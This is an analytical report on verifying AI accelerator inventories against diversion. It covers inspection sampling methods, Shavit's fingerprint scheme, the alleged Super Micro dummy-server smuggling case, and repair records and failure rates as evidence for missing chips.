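The calculation also assumes that inspectors miss replicas at random, as might happen if a tired inspector misread half the labels. But whether a replica passes depends on how well it is made, so repeating the label check may give the same result every time. If the errors were random, reading more labels would often be the cheapest remedy. Inspectors need a different test to catch the replicas that would always pass this one.

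Nuclear inspectors combine tests for a similar reason. In the IAEA's manual, a crude test can be as simple as tipping a container to feel whether it weighs about the right amount. A diverter could evade this test by taking only a little from each container. In the 12,000-item example, the manual assumes that the crude test misses any loss smaller than a fifth of an item's contents. To collect 1,500 kilograms in such small amounts, a diverter would have to tamper with at least 375 items instead of 75, so 96 precise measurements are enough to catch the tampering. The inspectors therefore plan 470 crude checks and 96 precise ones.

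Only part of this argument applies to accelerators. A diverter who takes less uranium from each container must tamper with more containers, but a convincing replica frees a whole accelerator for sale, just as a crude one does. Inspectors who want a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 convincing replicas still need about 295 thorough tests. They may accept a lower chance because convincing replicas are harder to make. For example, they could read 295 labels and then choose 70 of those devices at random for attestation, or for another test that a replica would fail. This would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 absent or crudely labelled devices, and a 50% chance of finding at least one of 100 replicas with perfect labels. The operator wouldn't know in advance which devices would get the harder test.

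### Shavit's sampling scheme

Shavit brought this kind of calculation to AI verification in 2023. The aim was to establish whether any chip had taken part in a forbidden training run, which is harder to detect than a missing accelerator.

Under the scheme, each chip's firmware occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, so a fingerprint is evidence of what the chip was training at that moment. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips in each monitoring period, and the operator has to produce training records that account for every fingerprint they find. The number of chips to sample per period, *s*, is:

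*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *qH*/(*aTC*))] × *T*<sub>m</sub>/*T*

Here *p* is the desired detection probability and *C* is the number of chips the operator owns. *H* is the number of operations in the forbidden run, *a* is how many operations one chip can perform per day, and *T* is the length of the run in days. The run therefore needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, which corresponds to *D* in the earlier formulas. *T*<sub>m</sub> is the monitoring period, and *q* is the chance that a participating chip recorded at least one fingerprint during it. If chips record a fingerprint every ten days on average and inspectors sample every 30 days, *q* is about 95%.

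So *q* acts as a recognition rate. Shavit also accounts for time. An operator could use fewer chips by stretching the run over more months, but each chip would then be exposed to more rounds of sampling, and the two effects almost cancel. The guarantee applies to runs at least twice the permitted size, because a fingerprint recorded before the run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample each year for a 90% chance of catching a training run within 30 days of its end. The figures below assume chips as fast as an H100. GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) and PaLM (Google, 2022) are language models, and the other rows are projections for larger models.

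| Training run | Operations | Samples a year if the operator has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion weights (projected) | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion weights (projected) | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

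Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Faster chips make the inspectors' job harder, since a run of the same size needs fewer of them.

The last column matters because several companies, or a government directing them, could each contribute a few chips to a shared run. To address this, Shavit treats all the world's chips as a single pool. For a pool of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take roughly 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 active inspectors in 2021. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) separately makes a rough estimate that the direct costs of inspecting AI data centres would be no higher than those states accept for nuclear inspections.

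The pool is now about twice as large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide by the research group Epoch AI. If all of them were as fast as Shavit assumed, inspectors would need about 470,000 samples a year, which would take 470 inspectors at the same number of checks per person. If the chips were only as fast as an H100 on average, 156,000 samples would be enough. The choice of limit affects the number of samples more than the corrections for chip count or speed do. Enforcing the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would take about ten times as many samples as enforcing a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>.

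Confirming that chips are present is easier than carrying out Shavit's scheme, although the samples are similar in size. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations completed in 30 days would need about 1,300 of Shavit's assumed chips. To have a 90% chance of noticing that 1,300 chips had disappeared from a pool of 10 million, inspectors would have to check about 18,000. Shavit's scheme requires about 19,000 checks a month, and for each one an inspector has to read the chip's log and examine it for tampering, and the operator has to match the fingerprints to training records. The scheme also depends on firmware and security features that Shavit acknowledged many chips already sold did not have. An inspector who only needs to confirm presence can check any chip with a trustworthy identifier, even one that is switched off, and may be able to come once or twice a year instead of every month.

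### Sampling by stratum

Inspectors have to test running accelerators differently from boxed ones, but a single random sample mixes the two. Statisticians deal with this by dividing the population into strata, or groups of similar items, and sampling each group separately. For accelerators, the obvious strata are running, spare, stored and in repair.

Suppose the 10,000 devices consist of 9,200 running, 300 spare, 400 in storage and 100 in repair. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 false entries, inspectors would check about 2.95% of each stratum, or 272, 9, 12 and 3 devices after rounding up. The total of 296 is almost the same as the 295 needed for a simple random sample of the whole site. However, stratified sampling guarantees that inspectors check some of the repair entries, while a simple random sample would include none of them about one time in 20.

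Even with only three checks in a stratum, an operator doesn't gain by spreading false entries across strata, because they must go unnoticed in every one. In an example from the IAEA's manual, a diverter takes material from five of a plant's seven strata. The chance of escaping notice is about 30% in each of the two largest, but only 4% in all five together.

Inspectors can sensibly check the same fraction of each group of devices when the devices are equally valuable and nothing else is known about them. If one model is twice as powerful as another, an operator can gain the same computing power by removing half as many, so inspectors should sample about twice the fraction of that model. They should also use existing evidence. If reliable attestation has accounted for all the running devices, inspectors can concentrate on the other 800, where finding ten false entries takes about 207 checks,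 compared with 2,590 for the whole site. Probably the most useful thing remote methods can do for a physical inspection is free inspectors to look for boxed accelerators, which those methods can't detect.

The strata come from the operator's own declaration, so inspectors also need to check that devices are in the right stratum. An operator that expected inspectors to skip the repair stratum could list its missing devices there. If a device declared as in storage is running in a rack, inspectors should record a discrepancy even if its serial number is correct.

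### Which list to sample from

A random sample is useful only if the operator can't change the register after learning which entries inspectors have chosen. Otherwise the operator could delete the entry for a device it can't produce and report that the device left last week. The operator should therefore give inspectors a copy of the register to keep before anyone draws the sample. Inspectors can draw it on arrival, which leaves the operator little time to bring in a missing device from elsewhere.

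The operator may also suspect the inspectors of rigging the random draw to reach its most sensitive racks. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a procedure that would address both concerns, designed for audits of private data such as secret test questions for AI models. The owner of the data first registers a digital fingerprint of every item with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public network that neither side controls issues a random number, and a fixed rule turns this number into a list of selected items. Anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards. For accelerators, rolling dice in front of both parties might be enough, provided that the inspectors already have the register.

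A dishonest owner could still cheat by registering several versions of the list, each in a different order, and presenting only the one with the most favourable draw. This works because the order determines which entries the random number selects. For a 10% sample of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, Karamuk and colleagues calculate that the chance of escaping detection rises from 35% with one list to 88% with five. The remedy is to accept only one list for each site and date, and to refuse a fresh draw if the operator claims something went wrong with the first.

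Inspectors also shouldn't accept substitutes. If the operator can't produce a selected device, for example because it is in a locked room or out on loan, the entry counts as a discrepancy until an inspector has seen it. Picking another entry would let the operator use excuses to keep false entries out of the sample.

Even a fair draw from the register can't select a device that isn't on it, so to test completeness inspectors have to sample from something else. They can, for example, choose rack positions and storeroom shelves at random and check whether whatever they find there is in the register. The same formula applies, with *N* now the number of positions. If ten of 1,250 server positions held undeclared servers, inspectors would need to look at about 324 positions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. They should count the positions themselves, because an operator that left a server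 out of the register would probably leave it off the rack map too.

Inspectors can also pick devices at random from the manufacturer's shipping list and ask the operator to show them, which may expose accelerators that arrived but never entered the register. This works best where the manufacturer knows the final customer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count could be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

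Inspecting a larger sample of devices at declared sites would not reveal undeclared sites. Baker notes that an earlier system of nuclear inspections, designed mainly for declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

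## Dummy servers shown to inspectors in the Super Micro case

A random sample protects against false entries only if inspectors can recognise a fake device. US prosecutors allege that in 2025 smugglers twice filled warehouses in Southeast Asia with fake servers for inspectors to count. The real servers, built by the Californian company Super Micro with Nvidia accelerators, had allegedly already gone to China.

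### The charges, a guilty plea and a denial

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in the company's Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. It says Super Micro shipped the servers to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which used a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million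 worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a text message in which Liaw pressed for deliveries before 13 May, when new US restrictions were due to start.

A new version of the indictment, announced on 8 December 2026, added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The four are in very different legal positions:

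| Person | Alleged role | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liaw | Directed the sales to Company-1 | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Chang | Arranged orders and managed auditors' access | At large |
| Sun | Brokered orders and staged dummy servers | Pleaded guilty to four counts; awaiting sentence |
| Shao | Ordered servers through his own companies for hidden customers | At large |

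Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October, and a court filing made the plea public the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea is part of an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed its terms. Sun's sentencing is expected on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

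The March indictment charged each man with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Sun admitted all three offences and a fourth, conspiring to obstruct justice. His admission doesn't prove every detail in the indictment or settle the charges against Liaw or Chang. The following account of the two inspections comes mainly from prosecutors, and no court has yet tested it at trial.

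### Super Micro's audit in August 2025

Super Micro's compliance team became wary of Company-1 as its orders grew. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the March indictment, the team put shipments on hold and started audits, while Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" Super Micro employee to carry out the inspection for an audit in late 2024. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

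A stricter audit followed in August 2025, again by a Super Micro employee. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't give the notice period, but the organisers evidently had time to prepare. According to Gerut, Sun's plan called for about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a 20-person shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. The organisers allegedly set out Super Micro boxes containing dummy servers, which the indictment defines as non-working physical replicas.

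The employee responsible for the audit was allegedly off site, "enjoying entertainment" that Company-1 had paid for. Sun sent the employee photographs and videos of the dummy servers with their false labels, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*. Sun then texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days.

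The figure of 2,107 comes from Sun's message, not from a published audit report, and it's unclear how many of those units were fake. The U.S. Department of Justice refers to thousands of dummy servers over the whole scheme, while Gerut writes of hundreds at this audit. If all 2,107 were dummies standing in for eight-accelerator servers, the audit overstated Company-1's holdings by 16,856 accelerators.

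Even if every unit was real, the count was of limited use unless the auditor knew how many there should have been. The 2,107 servers would have had to cost about $1.2 million each to account for all $2.5 billion of purchases. At the price Scher and colleagues give, eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025. Newer accelerators cost more, and Company-1 may have bought some of its servers after the audit or claimed that some were installed elsewhere. Still, an auditor with a stock balance would have had to ask where the rest were.

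### The Commerce Department's inspection in December 2025

Four months later BIS sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, an end-use check after delivery. The Justice Department's announcement again doesn't include how much notice was given, but Sun and another broker knew early enough to prepare. They allegedly reused some of the August dummies. They unboxed them, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded this.

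Sun allegedly met the officer under the name "Michael", claimed to work for Company-1's law firm and answered questions about the servers. According to AsiaOne, the indictment alleges that Sun made false statements about equipment that was supposedly in storage but had already gone to China.

It isn't clear whether the officer believed any of this. The Justice Department describes the staging as "an attempt to pass an inspection", which leaves open whether it worked. But Super Micro's chief executive wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the schemes had deceived both the company's compliance team and the federal authorities.

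TechRadar reports that BIS told Super Micro after the August audit that Company-1 was diverting its orders, and that the next check ended with BIS putting a hold on Company-1's shipments. Gerut, writing about the same indictment, mentions neither the warning nor the hold. If TechRadar's order of events is right, the officer already had reason to doubt the servers on arrival, and the dummies did not remove that doubt. The case is strong evidence that a company's audit can accept imitation servers, but weaker evidence that a government inspector did.

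### The companies' responses

Super Micro is not a defendant, a point it stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), published on the day of the arrests. Liang's letter five days later described the company as a victim. The company put Liaw and Chang on leave and dismissed Sun, and Liaw resigned from the board. In April the independent directors began an investigation that also covers the company's wider trade-compliance programme. Fortune (2026) reported that the law firm advising the directors had brought in forensic accountants for the investigation.

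Super Micro's claim to be a victim is plausible for its compliance team, which the August dummies were meant to deceive. But the alleged deceivers included a co-founder and board member, so the auditors were checking on a customer that one of their most senior colleagues wanted to keep. The company also had earlier experience with export compliance. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and it set up an in-house export-control programme around that time.

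Nvidia isn't a defendant either. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Nvidia doesn't service or support diverted systems and that enforcement is "rigorous and effective". Enforcement led to arrests, but only after Company-1 had been buying for about two years.

### Megaspeed and the boxes that Nvidia wanted to examine

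The December indictment extends the case to Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Prosecutors accuse Shao of using his own companies to hide who was really ordering the servers, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). They also say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed is not a defendant, and these allegations don't show that it is Company-1.

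The US inquiry into Megaspeed began after suspicious activity in 2024, according to News Made Clear's *US says Megaspeed chip inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024* (2026). Officials asked for records late that year, and in May 2025 BIS requested a broad set of Nvidia's sales records on Megaspeed, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* reported.

Nvidia also asked to examine certain Megaspeed units but met resistance, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026. He said some of Megaspeed's computers were still in boxes awaiting deployment. The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) reports that after that resistance, Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-ship list in June 2025. Huang couldn't immediately say whether Nvidia had told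 the Commerce Department of its concerns.

Megaspeed gave a different account, saying in November 2026 that it had cooperated with US inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because a company might let government officers in and still obstruct its supplier. Neither account shows whether the accelerators were there. To compare the visits properly with the later charges, an outsider would need to know how many devices the inspectors counted, how many boxes they opened and which serial numbers they matched.

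The resistance was still a useful warning. Five days after Huang's testimony, prosecutors announced charges alleging that servers had gone to China on Megaspeed's behalf, though they haven't publicly linked those servers to the boxes Nvidia wanted to examine. An inspector who can't open a box should record its contents as unverified, because counting the eight accelerators implied by its label would reward the operator for refusing to open it.

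Nvidia's response also had limited reach. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off. A supplier's no-ship list covers only its own sales, so a customer it refuses may buy from another seller that doesn't know about the refusal. BIS is better placed to act because it can warn every exporter.

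Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its accelerators. This could help resolve the matter, but the company under investigation chose the firm. The result will be much more convincing if the firm works from Nvidia's shipping records, opens boxes it selects itself and gives the serial numbers to BIS. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of the company. Investigators may therefore be able to test the census against evidence Megaspeed doesn't control.

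### Falsified documents in a Taiwanese case

Prosecutors in Taiwan brought a separate indictment in August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 accelerators. They allege that 74 of the servers went to China and that the paperwork was falsified. If each server held eight accelerators, those 74 contained 592.

An auditor who checks only paperwork will find no discrepancy between a false end-user statement and a matching false delivery note. At the declared site, the absence of 57% of the servers would be hard to hide from an inspector without dummies in their place. An inspector who asked to see five servers, picked at random from the 130 serial numbers, would have about a 99% chance of picking at least one that was missing.

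The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared false leases and end-user records for document checks and dummy servers for warehouse inspections. Documents supplied by the customer are less likely to expose such a scheme. An auditor could instead ask the landlord whether the lease is real and the electricity company whether the building has enough power for the servers.

### Checks that would have exposed the replicas

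The August audit apparently covered every unit in three warehouses, but only by looking at the outside. It failed because the chance of recognising a false device, as used in the sampling formula, was close to zero, and no number of checks could make up for that.

If inspectors had a test that reliably recognised a dummy, they would have needed to check only a small number of servers. If all 2,107 units were dummies, testing any one of them would have exposed the fraud. If only 300 were, testing 20 at random would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. The inspector has to choose the units, because the hosts could otherwise set aside a few genuine servers for testing.

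An inspector who only unpacked the dummies would have seen what looked like servers with serial-number stickers. To detect them, the inspector would have had to take the cover off and look for eight accelerator modules. The Justice Department doesn't describe the inside of the dummies. If they were empty, a look inside would have exposed them. A more careful forger could install broken or imitation modules, which are hard to tell from working ones because most of what an inspector can see is large metal heat sinks.

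Switching the servers on would have exposed any of the dummies, because they didn't work. This test is slower than opening a case, and a warehouse may not have a suitable electricity supply, though inspectors could take the selected servers to a site that does. A future forger could get around the test by putting a cheap computer inside the case and programming it to display the expected serial numbers.

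A cheap computer could not pass attestation, provided that inspectors kept it from relaying their challenge to a genuine accelerator elsewhere. For a warehouse of supposedly new, working servers, attesting 20 randomly chosen units would have been far stronger evidence than 2,107 photographs.

**Checking the hosts' credentials.** Calling the law firm on an independently found number would probably have exposed "Michael". It would not have exposed the servers, and since Company-1's executives allegedly took part in the scheme, one of them could have shown the officer the same boxes under a real name. Still, a false identity is easy to detect, and discovering one would have justified opening every box in the building.

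An independent outside auditor would have made it harder for Chang to choose a friendly inspector. The audit firm should report to the board's independent directors or to BIS, and neither the sales department nor the customer should be able to select its staff. Independence wouldn't have been enough, though, because the BIS officer was independent of Super Micro and still had to decide whether the servers in the boxes were real. An outside auditor could also accept photographs instead of visiting, unless the rules made an audit invalid when nobody attended.

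Better photographs alone would not have solved the problem. In August, even an embedded time and location could have been accurate, because the dummies were in the warehouse. Comparing photographs from different visits might have helped more. Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared in December after Sun and the other broker had changed labels, so the photographs might have shown the same distinctive scratch or dent under two serial numbers. To notice it, BIS would have needed the photographs from Super Micro's audit.

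Inspectors could also ask for the warehouse's surveillance footage from the days before a visit, along with its entry logs and delivery records. Footage of a hundred temporary workers and a fleet of forklifts would be difficult to explain as routine storage. A host could delete the footage or claim that the cameras were broken, but missing footage would be a reason to test more units.

Super Micro could also have asked why so many expensive servers were in warehouses. Accelerators lose value as newer models appear, and Company-1 was still ordering more while it supposedly had more than 2,000 servers in storage. There are innocent explanations, such as a delayed data centre. An auditor could have tested that explanation by visiting the building site, and then asked for a few of the stored servers to be connected and switched on.

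## Repair, return and replacement records

When inspectors can't find a declared device, the operator will often say that it broke and was sent back for repair. This may well be true, because accelerators fail often, but an operator that has sold the device could say the same thing to hide the sale. Inspectors can check the explanation because a repair usually involves other companies, which keep their own records.

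### The paper trail of one faulty accelerator

Take an H100 module whose serial number ends in 4471, installed in an eight-device server. In early March its memory starts to fail.

The repair record starts with an error log. When a row of the module's memory develops an error that the module can't correct, a spare row replaces it. According to Nvidia's *RMA Policy*, a failure flag appears if the same row fails again, if eight rows in the same section of memory already have replacements, or after 512 replacements in total. Software such as nvidia-smi can read the flag. The operator's monitoring system detects the errors and takes the server out of service.

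A technician then opens a maintenance ticket and tries simple remedies. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes this routine at Google, where each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. Tests lasting many hours establish whether the machine is healthy. If it isn't, software suggests a repair, a technician carries it out, and the cycle repeats until the machine passes or the case goes to an expert. Often the technician only has to unplug a part and plug it back in. A ticket for a faulty accelerator is therefore weak evidence that any accelerator left the building.

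If 4471 still fails, the operator asks the manufacturer for a return authorisation (RMA), a numbered approval to send back a faulty device. In *RMA Process* (2023), Nvidia asks customers to submit a file of system error messages and the results of a diagnostic program that tests the processor and memory. If the module passes the diagnostic, or the program won't run, the customer should show that the fault moves with the module to another server. The form also includes a question about visible damage. Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI* explains how a server's diagnostic report links a failed accelerator to its slot and serial number, so the operator can identify 4471 in the request.

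Customers with a support contract get a case number, and Nvidia starts the return only after one of its engineers confirms that the contract covers the device and that the device must be returned. The replacement may arrive first, and the customer then has ten days to ship the faulty device. If replacement number 9026 arrives on 8 March, the site may hold both modules until 18 March. An inspector who counts the devices while both are there will find one more than expected, even though the site has done nothing wrong.

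A carrier then takes module 4471 to a repair centre, which logs its arrival, tests it and either repairs or scraps it. If the repair succeeds, the module may return to the same operator or go to another customer as a replacement.

| Record | Who holds it | Can the operator alter it alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error log | The operator, and the manufacturer if it receives a copy | Yes, until the operator submits it |
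| Maintenance ticket and removal note | The operator | Yes |
| Return authorisation | The manufacturer or server maker | No, but the operator might obtain one with false logs |
| Shipping record | The carrier, and customs if the device crosses a border | No, but the sender describes the contents |
| Receipt and diagnosis | The manufacturer or repairer | No |
| Repair, replacement or scrapping | The manufacturer or repairer | No |
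| Installation of the replacement | The operator, and the manufacturer if its engineer did the work | Yes, unless an outside engineer did it |

The repair centre's receipt is the most valuable of these records because the centre opens the parcel, while a carrier can confirm only that it travelled. Under warranty, the manufacturer also has a financial reason to check carefully, because it could otherwise send a new accelerator in exchange for an empty box. If the device still responds, the centre should also read the number stored in it, because Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could move an identifier from one chip to another, such as a cheap broken one.

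Several companies may hold parts of the trail. Under Nvidia's *GPU Expert Support* (2025), Nvidia helps diagnose a fault, but the customer must arrange any hardware replacement through the company that built the server. Nvidia may then have the error logs for 4471 while the server maker has the return authorisation. Splitting the records this way is inconvenient for inspectors, but it makes the trail harder to falsify. If a server maker's staff invented a return to help a smuggler, inspectors could ask Nvidia whether it ever received the module.

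### Explaining missing and unfamiliar devices

To check the operator's account of 4471, inspectors should ask the manufacturer when the case was opened as well as when the module arrived. A case opened a week before the operator learned of the inspection is much better evidence than one opened the day after.

A return authorisation doesn't prove that a module was sent for repair. An operator could sell module 4471, then obtain an authorisation for it by submitting invented error logs. The lie would become apparent when nothing arrived at the repair centre. Inspectors should therefore treat a device as "in repair" only provisionally until they have a receipt showing that it arrived, and follow up any return still outstanding after the manufacturer's deadline.

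The same paperwork can explain why an unfamiliar device is present. If the manufacturer confirms that it sent 9026 to replace 4471, the operator can make the substitution in the register. If 9026 later fails, inspectors can follow the chain to the next serial number. The replacement might instead come from the operator's own stock of spares. Nvidia's *Value Add Support Services* describes spare parts that customers buy in advance for their DGX servers and manage themselves. The register should already list such a part as a spare, and inspectors should find one fewer in stock.

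If the operator says that a faulty device is still on site, an inspector can ask to see it and, if it starts, read its failure flag. This tests the device's declared condition as well as its presence. A device with a memory fault serious enough to qualify for return should have the flag set. But a device can fail in many other ways that the flag may not record, and the inspector can't read the flag if the device won't start.

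Inspectors also need to know what happened to a device after the repair centre received it. If the centre scrapped module 4471, a working accelerator with that serial number would be strong evidence of fraud. If the centre repaired it, the number might legitimately turn up at another company.

A lack of returns can also be suspicious. If a customer runs 1,000 accelerators for two years and 0.45% need replacing each year, it should have about nine replacements. The chance of having none would be roughly one in 8,000. The customer might be using its own spares or another repairer, or the accelerators might still be boxed and so not wearing out from use, but an inspector would have good reason to ask where they are.

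Nvidia's support rules make returns less likely after a secret sale. Nvidia requires customers to register the installation address where applicable, and its support ends when the product passes to another owner. It also ties its enterprise contracts to a particular company and requires notice when equipment moves. The new holder of a smuggled accelerator therefore can't easily claim support without revealing to Nvidia that a device sold to one company is now with another.

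### Repairs with few outside records

Large operators do much of their repair work themselves. Wen and colleagues used Google's repair histories to train their diagnostic system. Each history is a sequence of failed tests and attempted repairs that ends when the machine passes. Faking thousands of these histories convincingly would be difficult, because they would need plausible temperatures, error messages and failed attempts. But Google holds all of them, and because it also designs its own TPUs, no separate chip designer has a second set of repair records. As with the register, inspectors could require a copy of the repair tickets in advance, perhaps every month, so that the operator couldn't rewrite them after a visit.

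A manufacturer also doesn't always get the failed part back. Some customers don't want to return components that might contain sensitive data, so Nvidia sells a media retention service that lets them keep eligible parts and still receive replacements. If an operator uses such a service for an accelerator, the manufacturer can confirm from its records only that it sent a new one. Inspectors then have to see the old device or evidence of its certified destruction.

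Nvidia's accelerator warranties normally last three years, so the warranty on an H100 delivered in early 2023 would have expired in early 2026. Nvidia offers technical support to customers with active contracts, which may come with the original purchase or cost extra. Once the warranty ends, an operator may use an independent repairer or keep a broken device for parts. As H100s age, more of their repairs will probably go unrecorded by Nvidia.

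Independent repairers keep intake forms, test results and invoices, which are better evidence than the operator's own ticket. But a small repairer may depend on one large customer and have little reason to refuse a request for a false receipt. A licensing authority could accept only repairs by approved firms and require them to photograph each device on arrival and report its serial number directly to the authority. This would add some cost, and operators in countries with few approved repairers would wait longer for their equipment.

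Repair records are weakest when a repairer combines parts from failed modules. If one module has a working processor on a damaged circuit board and another has a dead processor on a sound board, a skilled repairer could move the working processor to the sound board and produce a functioning accelerator. The operator's register would still list both modules as broken, and the label on the repaired one would match the register. Attestation might expose the swap, because the processor's key would belong to a different module from the one named on the label.

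Inspectors should therefore keep a broken module in the count, as a possible source of a working accelerator, until someone has returned or destroyed its processor and memory. They should ask what the operator did with those parts.

### Expected failure rates

An operator with 20,000 accelerators might report that 500 failed and left the site last year. Published figures vary widely, so whether that number is reasonable depends on which figure it is compared with.

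Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. It comes from Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, who studied a scientific computing system at the University of Illinois with 1,056 A100s and H100s. Staff replaced four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days. Together the accelerators had accumulated about 1,340 device-years:

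6 ÷ 1,340 ≈ 0.45% a year

20,000 × 0.45% = 90 replacements a year

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a much higher figure for something different. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. It attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory, 220 in all:

(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9.1% a year

20,000 × 9.1% ≈ 1,800 faults a year

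The second result is 20 times the first, mainly because Meta counted interruptions to training rather than replacements. A restart may clear a fault, or the same accelerator may cause several interruptions before anyone removes it. Cui and colleagues recorded more than 16,600 critical errors and six replacements, or about 2,800 errors for each device replaced.

More recent data from Meta fall between the two. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Of 678 interruptions, 155 involved the GPUs' main memory and 50 their computing circuits. If each server holds eight GPUs, these faults occurred at a rate of about 3.2% per GPU per year.

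| Source | Equipment | What the rate counts | Yearly rate | Events a year in a fleet of 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cui and colleagues | 1,056 A100s and H100s | Physical replacements | 0.45% | 90 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from GPU computing and memory faults | 3.2% | About 630 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | Interruptions from GPU and memory faults | 9.1% | About 1,800 |

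Salpekar and colleagues attribute part of the improvement since Llama 3 to Meta fixing particular failure modes and isolating misbehaving GPUs more quickly. Faulty computing circuits had previously been the leading cause of interruptions. The researchers also found that faults recurred on the same machines, with 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations coming from only seven servers. Failure rates still vary within the company. At 100,000 GPUs, they report one failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times as many per GPU as in the smaller job.

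The true replacement rate in a busy commercial data centre is probably higher than 0.45%. The Illinois H100s were new, and an earlier version of the paper put their typical utilisation at only 20%. The H100s alone had a replacement rate of about 0.8% a year, though this is based on just two failures. The 0.45% estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only six failures. These are consistent with a true rate anywhere between roughly 0.16% and 0.97%, or 33 to 195 replacements a year in a fleet of 20,000.

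Another figure suggests that outside repair can be common. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If the rate refers to servers with eight accelerators, a fleet of 20,000 accelerators would have 600 to 1,500 server failures a year. Many of those would involve parts other than accelerators, such as cables and power supplies.

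This range is too wide for inspectors to judge the claim of 500 failures from published rates alone. If they accepted 1,800 losses as normal when the true number was 90, the operator could sell 1,710 working accelerators a year and report them as broken. The US licensing threshold for data centres is less than half that number, at roughly 760 H100s. If inspectors expected only 90 losses, they might accuse an honest operator that had received a bad batch.

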